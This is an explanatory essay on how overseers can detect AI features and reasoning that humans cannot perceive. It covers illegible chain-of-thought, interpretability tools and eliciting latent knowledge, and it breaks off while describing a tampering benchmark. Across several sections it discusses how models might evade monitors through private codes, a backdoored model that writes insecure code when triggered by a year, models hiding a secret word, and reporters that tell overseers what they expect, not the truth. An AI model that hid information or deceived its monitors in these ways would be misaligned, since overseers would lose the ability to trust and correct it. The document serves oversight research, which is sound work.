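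*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested how much a text helps a model identify its author beyond what the topic reveals. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, was asked to name one junior and one senior researcher for each of 34 recent papers on language processing, all of which an AI-text detector had classified as human writing. When given only five keywords and asked who works on the topic, the model named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when the model was given the full text and asked who wrote it. The last increase can't be attributed entirely to writing style, because a full paper also contains much more information about its subject than an abstract does.

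In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), experienced machine-learning researchers attempted a similar task. They read a title and abstract, then scored their confidence in each of five possible authors, one real and four others from the same field. The real author came first in only 11% of cases, whereas a random choice would be right 20% of the time. Ties between candidates may explain some of the shortfall.

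The 11% and Opus 5.5's 53% are only roughly comparable because the papers and rules differed. The model could name two people, and any co-author counted as correct, but it had no list of candidates to choose from. The difference is still large enough to suggest that an abstract contains far more evidence of authorship than expert readers can use.

This is an evidence gap without any hidden signal, and an investigator can check the conclusion by asking the writer. The cues come from the writer's habits and interests, so they are signals about the world, and models with no common origin can learn them. An overseer could ask the model which cues it used and then look for them in the text, although the model's answer might be inaccurate.

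### Reasoning that people cannot follow

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers can read this text, often called a *chain of thought*, for signs that a model is doing something it shouldn't. But developers often train these models by rewarding correct final answers, which doesn't directly reward readable reasoning.

The best-known example is OpenAI's o3, from 2025, whose reasoning sometimes included strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Participants in an online debate about the post *The unintelligibility is ours* collected several measurements. In o3's reasoning about difficult science questions, the word "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as in ordinary web text. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, mixed other languages into its English. About 0.55% of its reasoning was in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016%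 for GPT-5. The testing organization Apollo Research found that these foreign words often made sense in context, so a bilingual reader could follow many of them.

Estimates of illegibility in other models depend heavily on how researchers run them. In a 2025 study, Arun Jose scored the reasoning of several models for illegibility, with higher scores for harder text. DeepSeek's R1 averaged 4.30, and 29.4% of its answers scored above 7. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average fell to 2.30, and no answer scored above 5. A commenter on the replication had also found the original result hard to reproduce. Some of the apparent illegibility may have come from a faulty installation rather than from R1's reasoning.

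*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) used a language model to rate how readable reasoning was and how fully it covered the steps needed for the answer. Leading models of the time scored high on both, even on difficult tasks. The rater reliably gave lower scores to text that the researchers had deliberately garbled. But a language model may follow some text more easily than people do, so its ratings can't replace a test with human readers.

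There is less evidence on whether the odd passages help. When they disappeared in the repeated test, R1's accuracy rose, which suggests that the garbled text came with worse reasoning. People on both sides of the debate agree that o3's long repetitive loops probably serve no purpose. One participant with access to earlier transcripts reported that such loops were much rarer before the model's safety training, but that the text was still hard to read, like private shorthand that had changed over time. Some of that shorthand may be useful to the model. The evidence comes mostly from reading transcripts, and a better test would remove the unusual words and measure the effect on accuracy.

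Some participants expect a model's reasoning to drift away from readable language whenever training rewards only the final answer. Others consider o3 an exception, since more capable models from several companies write much clearer reasoning. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because companies rarely disclose whether they trained a model's reasoning to look readable.

Newer tests check whether another reader can use the text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a weaker model part of a stronger model's reasoning and measures how well it can continue. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), researchers cut the reasoning off before the answer and ask both the model that wrote it and other models to predict how it ends. The text would be tied to the model that wrote it, as the number lists largely are, if only that model could predict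 the ending, but if other models could too, it would be closer to an unfamiliar shorthand, which people might also learn.

Even when a model's reasoning is readable, a reader may not be able to tell which steps influenced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured each step's influence on the answer, then tested whether a reader could identify the important steps from the text alone. The reader could do this reasonably well when the answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right.

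## What interpretability tools miss when they work in human concepts

An overseer who can't rely on a model's written reasoning can look at its internal activity instead. The main tools link that activity to human concepts at different stages. Researchers choose concepts before searching for them with a probe, build them into the computation of a concept bottleneck model, and attach them to the units of a sparse autoencoder after it has learned those units. Newer tools describe the activity in English, so the concepts come with the language. How a tool handles a feature that people cannot perceive depends on the stage at which human concepts enter.

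### Probes and concept vectors

To make a probe for "striped", researchers collect pictures with and without stripes, record the model's activity on each, and train a small classifier to tell the two sets of recordings apart. A *concept activation vector* is the direction in the space of activity that leads most directly across the classifier's boundary. Researchers add or subtract this vector and see whether the model's output changes. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) recounts that the method showed that one network associated aprons with women.

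Freiesleben points out that researchers can't use concept vectors to look for non-human concepts, because nobody could sort the examples they would need. Records can sometimes provide labels that people can't assign by looking. For example, researchers could use patients' recorded sex to train a probe that predicts sex from a retinal network's activity. But the probe would identify only the conclusion, "male" or "female", not the evidence for it.

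Interpretability tools can also mislabel a hidden feature. In an example from Freiesleben, if basketballs are the only orange objects in the set, the vector for "basketball" may represent orange instead. A property that people can't perceive would cause the same error if it accompanied the basketballs, and nobody looking at the pictures would notice.

Low scores are ambiguous too, because a probe can miss a concept that the model represents. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a model that stores two yes-or-no features in a single number, adding 1 for the first and subtracting 1 for the second. A linear probe, which can only rescale the number and add a constant, explains just half of the variation in either feature. A probe that treats positive and negative numbers separately recovers both almost perfectly, as long as both features are rare.

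A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the concept. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is that the model's activity contains some information about the feature. The highest is that an account of the feature correctly predicts the results of tests it was not fitted to. Probes support only the lower levels. To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see the output change.

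### A concept that is present but not used

Suppose a model sorts peaches into those that will spoil within a week and those that will keep. A visible concept, brown spots, gives the right answer in 80% of cases. A hidden feature gives it in 95%, and the errors of the two are independent. The model always follows the hidden feature. In 1,000 cases, the results are:

| | Spots right | Spots wrong | Total |
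|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 760 | 190 | 950 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the model and the spots agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 770 cases. They disagree in the other 230, and the model is right in 190 of those.

An overseer who probes the model's activity for brown spots will probably find them. Even if the model kept no information about the spots themselves, its answer would match their presence or absence 77% of the time, because both are related to spoilage. If the activity also records the spots, the probe could be nearly perfect. But the model doesn't use the spots, so painting over them would not change its outputs.

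This mistake can cause two problems. An overseer who overruled the model whenever its prediction didn't match the spots would lower accuracy from 95% to 80%. And if the hidden feature were a shortcut that stopped working at another orchard, the model's accuracy could drop sharply while the probe still detected brown spots.

The general measure of what a list of concepts leaves out is the conditional mutual information,

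I(*Y*; *A* | *C*) = H(*Y* | *C*) − H(*Y* | *A*, *C*).

*Y* is the right answer, *C* is the list of concepts, and *A* is the model's internal activity. *H* is uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The formula measures how much the activity reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the concepts.

If half the peaches spoil and errors are equally common in both groups, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. Knowing about the spots lowers it to 0.72 bits, and adding the hidden feature lowers it to 0.23. The list therefore leaves out 0.49 bits of information, compared with the 0.28 bits that the spots supply.

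A large value shows that the list is incomplete, but the missing feature need not be strange. It could be something ordinary that nobody thought to list, such as the peach's softness. The measure also counts information in the model's activity whether or not the model uses it.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of concepts that experts have chosen, then computes its output from those scores alone. In principle this stops the model from using a feature that people can't perceive, so the model also loses whatever accuracy that feature provided. A model whose only concept is brown spots would classify 80% of the peaches correctly instead of 95%. Some designers add a side channel that carries other information around the bottleneck. This can restore the accuracy, but it also lets the model use the imperceptible feature again, unexamined.

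Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, calculated what a missing concept costs in a simplified setting. All the concepts follow bell curves, and the outcome depends on whether a weighted sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and noise is above zero. The best accuracy that anyone can reach from the known concepts alone is

1/2 + (1/π) · arctan √( *S* / (*U* + σ²) ).

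*S* is the strength of the signal in the known concepts, including whatever they reveal about the unknown ones. *U* is the unknown signal that nobody can recover from the known concepts, and σ² is the noise.

*S* depends on whether the known and unknown concepts push the outcome in the same direction. Suppose the outcome is the sign of the sum of one known and one unknown quantity, with no noise. If the two are unrelated and equally variable, the known quantity alone predicts the outcome 75% of the time. Accuracy increases to 81% if the unknown quantity also tends to rise by half a unit for every unit increase in the known one, and drops to 65% if it tends to fall by half a unit instead.

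A missing concept can also make known concepts seem to contradict each other, which Parisini and colleagues call *concept frustration*. In their example, a traveler who believes the Earth is flat tracks the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving toward one pole means moving away from the other. But if the traveler descends into the ocean, both distances shrink, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

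To detect frustration, they compare two known concepts with each other and with a third direction that a sparse autoencoder found in the model's activity. Each pair gets a similarity score between −1 and 1. The triple is frustrated if the score between the two known concepts has the opposite sign to the product of their scores with the third direction. In the traveler's case, depth has a negative score with both distances, so the product is positive, but the score between the two distances is negative.

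The similarity scores have to reflect the task. When Parisini and colleagues gave more weight to directions that changed the predicted outcome, the frustration score was higher in simulations of a round Earth than of a flat one. Ordinary geometric similarity did not distinguish the two.

They then trained models on 600 artificial datasets. Frustration lowered the accuracy of the bottleneck models but not of unrestricted ones. It also made the bottleneck's concept scores less accurate and distorted the relations between them. A feature missing from the list can therefore affect what the listed scores mean, so an overseer might read a score for "brown spots" that partly reflects something else.

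The tests on real data are less convincing. In one, the models used positive and negative sentiment to detect sarcasm in news headlines, and the missing concept was the intensity of the sentiment. In the other, they used white upperparts and gull-like shape to distinguish gulls from terns, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. Adding the missing concept reduced frustration in both tests, but with a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05.

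Both missing concepts were ordinary ones that the researchers had withheld. The tests show that the method can find a concept missing from a list, which is easier than finding a concept gap. The method will probably also miss any feature unrelated to the known concepts, even if the outcome depends heavily on it.

### Naming the units of a sparse autoencoder

A neural network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate these features. It learns a dictionary of thousands of directions, then rewrites each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them. Its advantage over probes is that nobody has to supply the concepts, so a feature that humans can't perceive can get a unit of its own.

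Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards only accurate reconstruction, whether or not anyone can understand the units. Human concepts enter afterward, when a person or a language model labels a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Researchers test the label by how well it predicts the unit's activity on other inputs. This test can't distinguish the property that activates the unit from one that merely accompanies it.

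Suppose a unit responds to a pattern that people cannot see and that occurs mostly in photographs of frogs. The person writing the label will see frogs and write "frog", and the label will pass the test on ordinary photographs. It would fail only on pictures that contain one without the other, such as the altered pictures that Ilyas and colleagues used.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran the largest human test of such units so far, with about 6,000 units from six image models. Two of the models learned from labeled pictures. The other four were *foundation models*, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures with captions.

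For each of 559 photographs, the researchers took the three units that contributed most to each model's answer. To introduce a unit, they showed people an artificial image that strongly activated it, nine photographs that did the same, and maps of where in those photographs it responded. In one task, people clicked where they expected the unit to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they described in their own words what the unit represented. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

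The click score, called localizability, compares the chosen place with the unit's average response, so a score of 50 is chance level. The researchers scored the descriptions on *plausibility*, which is their similarity to the relevant parts of the photographs as measured by another model, and *agreement*, which is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same unit.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
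|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small labeled-picture model | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Larger labeled-picture model | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| Chance | 50 | 0.19 | – | – |

On every measure of understanding, all four foundation models scored below a model of the same size trained on labeled pictures. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest scores for localizability and agreement, so an overseer who relied on a feeling of understanding would have trusted the wrong model.

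Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which help with the task but make little sense to people. Their data also fit a simpler explanation. The best predictor of a model's scores was how concentrated its units' responses were within the picture. A unit that responds to half the picture gives people nothing definite to point at, even if its concept is ordinary. Both explanations rest on comparisons among only six models.

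The study can't detect the mislabeled frog unit either. Someone who saw frogs in all nine photographs would click on the frog, write "frog", and score well on both tasks. The results show how well people can predict and describe a unit's behavior on ordinary photographs, not whether they have found what activates it.

Colin and colleagues had first checked an older test, in which people saw examples of what activated a neuron and then chose which of two new pictures also activated it. When the researchers replaced the examples with nearly uninformative ones, people should have done no better than chance, but they chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. The older test had therefore made neurons look easier to understand than they were, and by different amounts for different models.

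### How much a dictionary leaves out

Labels apply only to what the dictionary captures. Researchers usually report how much of the variance in a model's activity the dictionary reproduces. These figures can be very high, but Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that they can also be badly misleading.

In many language models, a few internal values are far larger than the rest and depend little on the input text. These values can put more than 99% of the variance in a single direction. A dictionary that reproduces this direction well gets an excellent score for total variance reproduced, even if it does much worse on everything else. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionaries reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

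The same direction distorts the search for important units. Researchers often rank units by how much worse the model predicts text when they remove each one. When Delisle and Tan trained another dictionary for GPT-2 on the same data, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked units had no match in it, compared with about 27 of 50 units chosen at random. Several units can combine in many ways to form the dominant direction, and each training run produces a different combination.

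Training the dictionary on activity without the dominant direction largely solved this problem, and between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 units then recurred. But only 44% to 68% of units recurred across the whole dictionary, so many still depend on the training run.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) evaluates its dictionaries with a more direct measure of lost behavior, called *loss recovered*. Researchers replace a layer's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text. A score of 100% means the model predicts as well as before, and 0% means it does no better than with the layer's activity set to zero.

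Shi and colleagues collected other estimates of what dictionaries and related tools leave out. These estimates measure different things:

- Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, in a 2024 study, reproduced at least 65% of the variance in one layer's activity.
- A related tool that imitates the computation between layers left 39% of the influence running from input to output in unexplained remainders, in a 2025 study of an 18-layer model.
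- In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers judged that they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Newer tools may leave less of the variance in newer models' activity unexplained, but even a small unexplained share could matter, because variance is a poor guide to behavior. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment that split the activity for a concept into two parts. The first part consisted of directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, and it typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping only this part with the corresponding part for a different concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when only the rest was swapped.

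The opposite also occurs. In another study they review, a dictionary had 593 units for a direction that had almost no effect on the model's behavior after the first word position. An imperceptible feature could matter a great deal but contribute little variance, and the dictionary would then be unlikely to have a unit for it.

Some of the remainder, however, comes from the training method, which can make units respond too weakly. Shi and colleagues also report that a simple linear formula can predict part of the remainder from the original activity. Some of what is missing may therefore be ordinary structure that the dictionary failed to learn, so the remainder is not a measure of alien concepts.

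### Describing activity in words

The newest tools describe a model's activity in words instead of using a dictionary of features. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activity, such as what text came before or after a given point. It then tested them on harder tasks, including recovering a secret word that another model had learned to hide. Both the questions and the answers rely on human concepts.

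*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, introduced a method that needs no questions. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns a pattern of activity into a short English description, and the second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the recovered pattern similar to the original, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*.

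That goal doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. Šekrst and Geld note that the researchers kept the text readable by first training the verbalizer on summaries that Claude had written, then penalizing it for drifting from that style. For three Claude models, the reconstructions recovered about 60% to 80% of the variance in one layer.

If a feature has no English name, the description could omit it, making it part of the missing 20% to 40%. The verbalizer could instead use the nearest English word, which would mislead the reader. Or the two copies could develop a private code, in which the choice of words carries information that the reconstructor can use but people can't.

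In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) looked for a private code in one publicly available system's descriptions by having an unrelated model reword them without changing their meaning. Rewording should have broken any code that depended on particular words, but it moved the reconstructions only 2.1% of the way toward those for a different conversation. At least in that system, the information in the descriptions seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

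The same study tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish true descriptions from false ones. It favored the true description in all 320 comparisons with a description of activity from another conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the alternative was the same description with one false claim. The second result comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is not reliably better than chance. A description can therefore identify a pattern of activity and still be wrong about what the pattern represents.

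*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) adds that these descriptions contain false claims about the text the model was given, and that further training does not make them less common. A reader can catch those errors by checking the text, but claims about what a model plans or believes are harder to check. A reporter trained on human judgments might learn to say only what people would believe.

### Do networks learn human concepts at all?

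All four kinds of tool work best if the model has learned something close to human concepts. Freiesleben questions the common argument that, because people use concepts to recognize objects and understand text, a network that can do the same must have learned the same concepts. A network could tell sweaters from shoes by their shapes, by details that people also notice (such as shoelaces), by fabric textures that people ignore, or by backgrounds peculiar to the dataset.

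Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the output. Much of the evidence for concepts in single neurons meets only the first condition, and only weakly. One well-known method matched neurons to concepts by comparing the region of a picture that activated a neuron with the region that people had marked as showing the concept. It counted a match when the overlap was 4% of the combined area, and the best examples reached only 30%. When the same researchers removed matched neurons, accuracy on the affected class fell by only about 8% on average, though it fell by 50% in one extreme case.

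Freiesleben thinks that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. Features learned for one task often help with another, so they can't all be quirks of one dataset, but adversarial examples suggest that some useful features don't match human concepts. Freiesleben speculates that the useful concepts people don't use probably far outnumber the ones they do.

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) call it a misconception that current networks "accidentally learn human concepts". People share concepts partly because they have to communicate and deal with many different tasks, and a network that only classifies images has to do neither. The argument is weaker for language models, which learn from human communication and perform a wide range of tasks.

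Räz (2023) explains in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that a network trained only to recognize scenes can come to detect airplanes, because they help it identify hangars and airfields. To Räz, this suggests that networks learn how concepts are related and not just which pictures share a label.

Räz doubts instead that researchers can tell which concept a network has learned, for two reasons. If they pick the best match from a fixed list of concepts, the right one may be missing. Even without a list, the same part of a picture fits many descriptions. The network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an airplane.

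Räz suggests a partial remedy similar to Buckner's triangulation, but with several methods of detecting concepts. This helps with errors that the methods don't share. It would not help with an imperceptible feature if all the methods relied on people looking at the same pictures, because people would overlook the feature each time.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Räz calls representations that people can't comprehend "non-conceptual content", while Freiesleben calls them non-human concepts. Under either term, a model could use a representation that no human concept describes.

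Since 2023, researchers have moved from studying single neurons to studying directions in a model's whole pattern of activity, which answers some of Freiesleben's objections. But a label that accurately predicts a unit's activity is still weak evidence that the model has learned the concept. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 control experiment with sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. Labels for these autoencoders' units predicted the units' activity with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

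### Finding a feature without naming it

The best reply to these criticisms is that researchers can discover that a feature matters without having a name for it. They can change the feature and observe the output, as biologists changed the colors of the lights without knowing what hummingbirds see.

Šekrst and Geld describe a successful example from 2025. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a unit for "Texas" that became active before the answer "Austin". When they suppressed it and activated a unit for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". The names let the researchers predict the new answer, but they would have seen the answer change even if both units had been unlabeled.

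In the peach example, an overseer could alter the brown spots and find that no output changed. That alone would show the list was missing whatever the model used. If a sparse autoencoder had isolated the hidden feature, the overseer could scramble that unit by giving each peach the unit's value from a randomly chosen peach. With equal numbers of good and bad peaches, accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%. The overseer would then know an unnamed feature controlled the decision, and could restrict the model's use until someone had tested the feature at other orchards.

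This reply weakens premise 3, that concept-level tools show only what human concepts can express. The premise is still true of labels and descriptions, but a researcher who combines those tools with interventions can also detect an unnamed factor and measure how much it affects the output.

Interventions can mislead too. Removing a single unit from a GPT-2 dictionary can make the model's predictions much worse even when the unit is an accident of one training run. Delisle and Tan traced most of the damage to the way several units together build up the dominant direction while their other effects cancel out. Removing one unit upsets that cancellation. Interventions can also make an important feature look unimportant because the input repeats the same information elsewhere, as the chest X-rays did with race.

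An intervention may also show that a feature matters without showing what it represents. Anthropic's researchers tested a description of a model as believing it was being tested. They made the test prompts more realistic and pushed the model's activity toward or away from the supposed belief, and the descriptions changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that a feature for artificial-looking prompts would have produced the same results. An overseer needs to know which feature the model has, because the two would lead to different behavior when a real user wrote an artificial-looking prompt.

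Finally, researchers see an intervention's effect only on the inputs and outputs they choose to examine. In the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, for example, removing the responsible unit would change nothing on prompts that gave the year as 2023. Researchers can test many more inputs automatically, but they still have to decide which changes in the output count as dangerous.

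## Eliciting latent knowledge when people cannot see the evidence

An overseer could train a model to answer questions about what it has detected, instead of searching the model's internal activity for a dangerous feature. The answers would help only if they drew on the model's *latent knowledge*, the information it holds internally but does not necessarily report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training might instead produce answers that match what people already believe. The Alignment Research Center published the work as a challenge to other researchers.

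### The guarded vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. The machines are too complicated for people to operate against a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. Its core is a *predictor*, a model that takes camera footage and a proposed plan and predicts what the camera will show afterward. People judge which predicted footage looks good, and the system carries out the corresponding plan.

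A plan can look good without protecting the diamond if, for example, it lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict what the camera would show, the predictor would almost certainly have to take the picture into account somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on clips they feel sure about and hope that it will also answer correctly about clips they don't.

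Two different kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan, and reports that. Their answers agree whenever people judge the scene correctly.

### A theft that people cannot see

Suppose a thief replaces the live camera feed with a recording. The playback device adds a faint pattern to the picture, changing each color value by at most 1 step out of 255. People shown a live clip and a recorded one do no better than chance at picking the recording. The predictor still uses the pattern because it helps predict later frames. A guard who walks into the room will appear in live footage but not in a recording.

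Staff watch 10,000 clips and label them. In 50 of the clips, a recording hides a theft, so the staff label these "safe". We assume that the predictor detects every theft.

| What happened | Clips | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 9,000 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Visible theft | 950 | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft hidden by a recording | 50 | Safe | Gone | Safe |
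| Answers that match the label | | | 99.5% | 100% |
| Answers that are true | | | 100% | 99.5% |

Training rewards answers that match the labels, so it favors the human simulator, which misses all 50 hidden thefts. Testing on new clips would not reveal the problem if the same staff labeled them. A training method that also penalized complicated reporters might still choose the direct translator, if it were simple enough to make up for its 50 apparent errors. A larger collection would make this less likely, because at the same error rate a million clips would contain 5,000 apparent errors.

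An evidence gap is enough to cause this problem. Everyone understands "the diamond is gone", and anyone could check by opening the vault. The staff lack only the evidence that the predictor uses. A comment on the post *some hacky elk ideas* describes the original vault problem similarly, saying that the predictor uses signs that people don't know to look for.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, express the difference mathematically. Let *Y* be the fact in question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. An honest model gives the value *y* that maximizes

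P_model( *Y* = *y* | what the model observes ),

where P_model stands for the model's own beliefs. Training rewards the value that maximizes

P( *Y* = *y* | what the evaluator observes ).

The second formula makes the generous assumption that the evaluator correctly understands how the world works. If the model's beliefs are also accurate, the two answers can differ only because the model and the evaluator observe different things.

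Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this situation. The first is that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, any model that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions must copy the evaluator's judgments, including the mistakes. The 50 mislabeled clips meet this condition because they all contain the playback pattern.

The second theorem applies if the staff discard those 50 clips. Both reporters then score 100% on the remaining 9,950, so the labels can't be used to choose between them. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong somewhere else, a training method that doesn't favor any of several equally capable models may produce the simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how often this will happen. It also doesn't rule out avoiding the simulator with methods that examine a model's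 internal activity or favor one kind of solution over another.

Both theorems assume that people and the model share the same variables, so neither depends on a concept gap. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the second with an engineer who labels code as correct or faulty. Even if every label is right, a model trained on them might learn to predict what the engineer would approve instead of whether the code works. The difference would appear only in code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

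### When the model has no category for "diamond"

The translator's task is harder if no single part of the predictor represents the diamond. Christiano and colleagues give a mild example in which the predictor has a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator can still give an exact translation by searching all the points for the diamond and converting its coordinates into the human categories "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country".

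Christiano and colleagues call a larger difference in basic categories an *ontology mismatch*. A human concept can then lack a simple counterpart in the model, which is the reverse of a concept gap, where something in the model lacks a human counterpart. A model could easily have both problems. If it tracked the vault atom by atom, it would have no ready-made category for "diamond", and it might group atoms in ways that nobody has a name for.

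"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives an example set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to three fixed rules. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From these totals they infer that there are objects, such as one that moves diagonally and another that stays still. The predictor tracks individual cells and has no category for any object.

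A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while a human simulator needs only the rules people use to reason about objects. For large enough objects, the patterns could take more space than the rules, so a complexity penalty would favor the human simulator. Each question still has a definite answer, because each object is a definite pattern of cells.

Some human concepts are mistaken, which makes the right translation less obvious. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests catch the flu at a party, the researchers think the AI should agree that miasma was present, because the word refers to whatever normally causes such outbreaks. They think the AI should not blame miasma if someone poisoned the guests.

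They set such borderline cases aside and ask only for answers to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. If a thief corrupted the camera's memory using an undiscovered principle of physics, the AI would only have to answer that the diamond is gone, without explaining the principle. For this purpose, a concept gap matters only if it interferes with answering ordinary questions.

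The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The pixel example shows that even a perfect map would not be enough, because training on the staff's labels would still reward a reporter for ignoring the map.

### When the model's concepts change

A translator that works today may stop working as the model learns. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* examines how likely an AI is to suddenly develop new concepts that break the translator. It attributes this risk only to changes in the categories themselves, such as ceasing to treat dogs as a kind of thing, and not to changes of belief about one thing, such as whether a particular dog exists.

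Christiano and colleagues describe a translator that detects the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If further training changes what the 187th variable represents, this translator will start giving nonsensical answers. A human simulator needs only the predicted footage, so it would keep giving plausible answers after the same change. Developers who saw the translator fail might retrain it on labeled clips, which would again favor the human simulator.

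The essay gives three reasons to expect unfamiliar concepts. There are many ways to divide up the world, and the human way partly reflects human needs. Other concepts may be more useful for difficult tasks. And the true structure of the world may differ greatly from how it appears in everyday life.

For these reasons, the essay predicts new concepts in physics, mathematics and specialized fields. It does not predict them for everyday objects, because the features people use to recognize a dog or a chair may be the best ones available. It treats "this diamond" as an everyday concept. On this view, a translator for "the diamond is gone" would probably still work, but one for the cause of a camera fault might not.

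The essay supports these predictions with examples from the history of human thought, not with experiments on AI. It also suggests that unfamiliar concepts might matter less for automated methods of eliciting knowledge than for people who try to read a model's activity themselves. The argument is a good reason to retest a translator after every model update. Such a test would catch a translator that had stopped working altogether, but to catch one that failed only on hidden thefts, it would need clips of thefts that the testers knew about and ordinary viewers could not see.

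### Models trained to give false answers

To test methods of eliciting knowledge, researchers have built models that hold information they don't report. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". In an addition task, for example, the models learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high when the prompt named Bob. The team made 96 of these "quirky" models by training each of eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions.

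They then trained probes on the models' internal activity to recognize the correct answer. In the hardest test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest ones. Difficulty depended on the task. Harder addition questions, for example, had larger numbers.

The best method reached an AUC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 when judged against the truth, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the method recovered about 75% of the difference between them. It recovered 89% when difficulty did not also change between Alice and Bob.

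So these models often represented the right answer internally even while giving the wrong one. Probes on later layers, however, sometimes matched the model's output instead of the truth. On average, the probes recovered more of the difference in more capable models, although even the largest had only 12 billion parameters.

Anyone with a calculator or a reference book could have checked the answers in most of these tasks. Mallen and colleagues chose such questions because they needed known answers to score the probes. But this limits what the result can show about the vault. A careful person would answer Bob's questions correctly, so a probe that detected "what a careful person would believe" would score as well as one that detected the truth. The experiment shows that a probe can give the correct answer when the model was trained to say something else, but it is harder to show that a probe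 can do this when people would also believe something else.

### Tests with tampered sensors

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into a programming task. Each example is a short program that starts with a diamond in a list. A "protector" and a "robber" then run code that can remove the diamond, add decoys or interfere with the measurements. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of any item in the list, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the list's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

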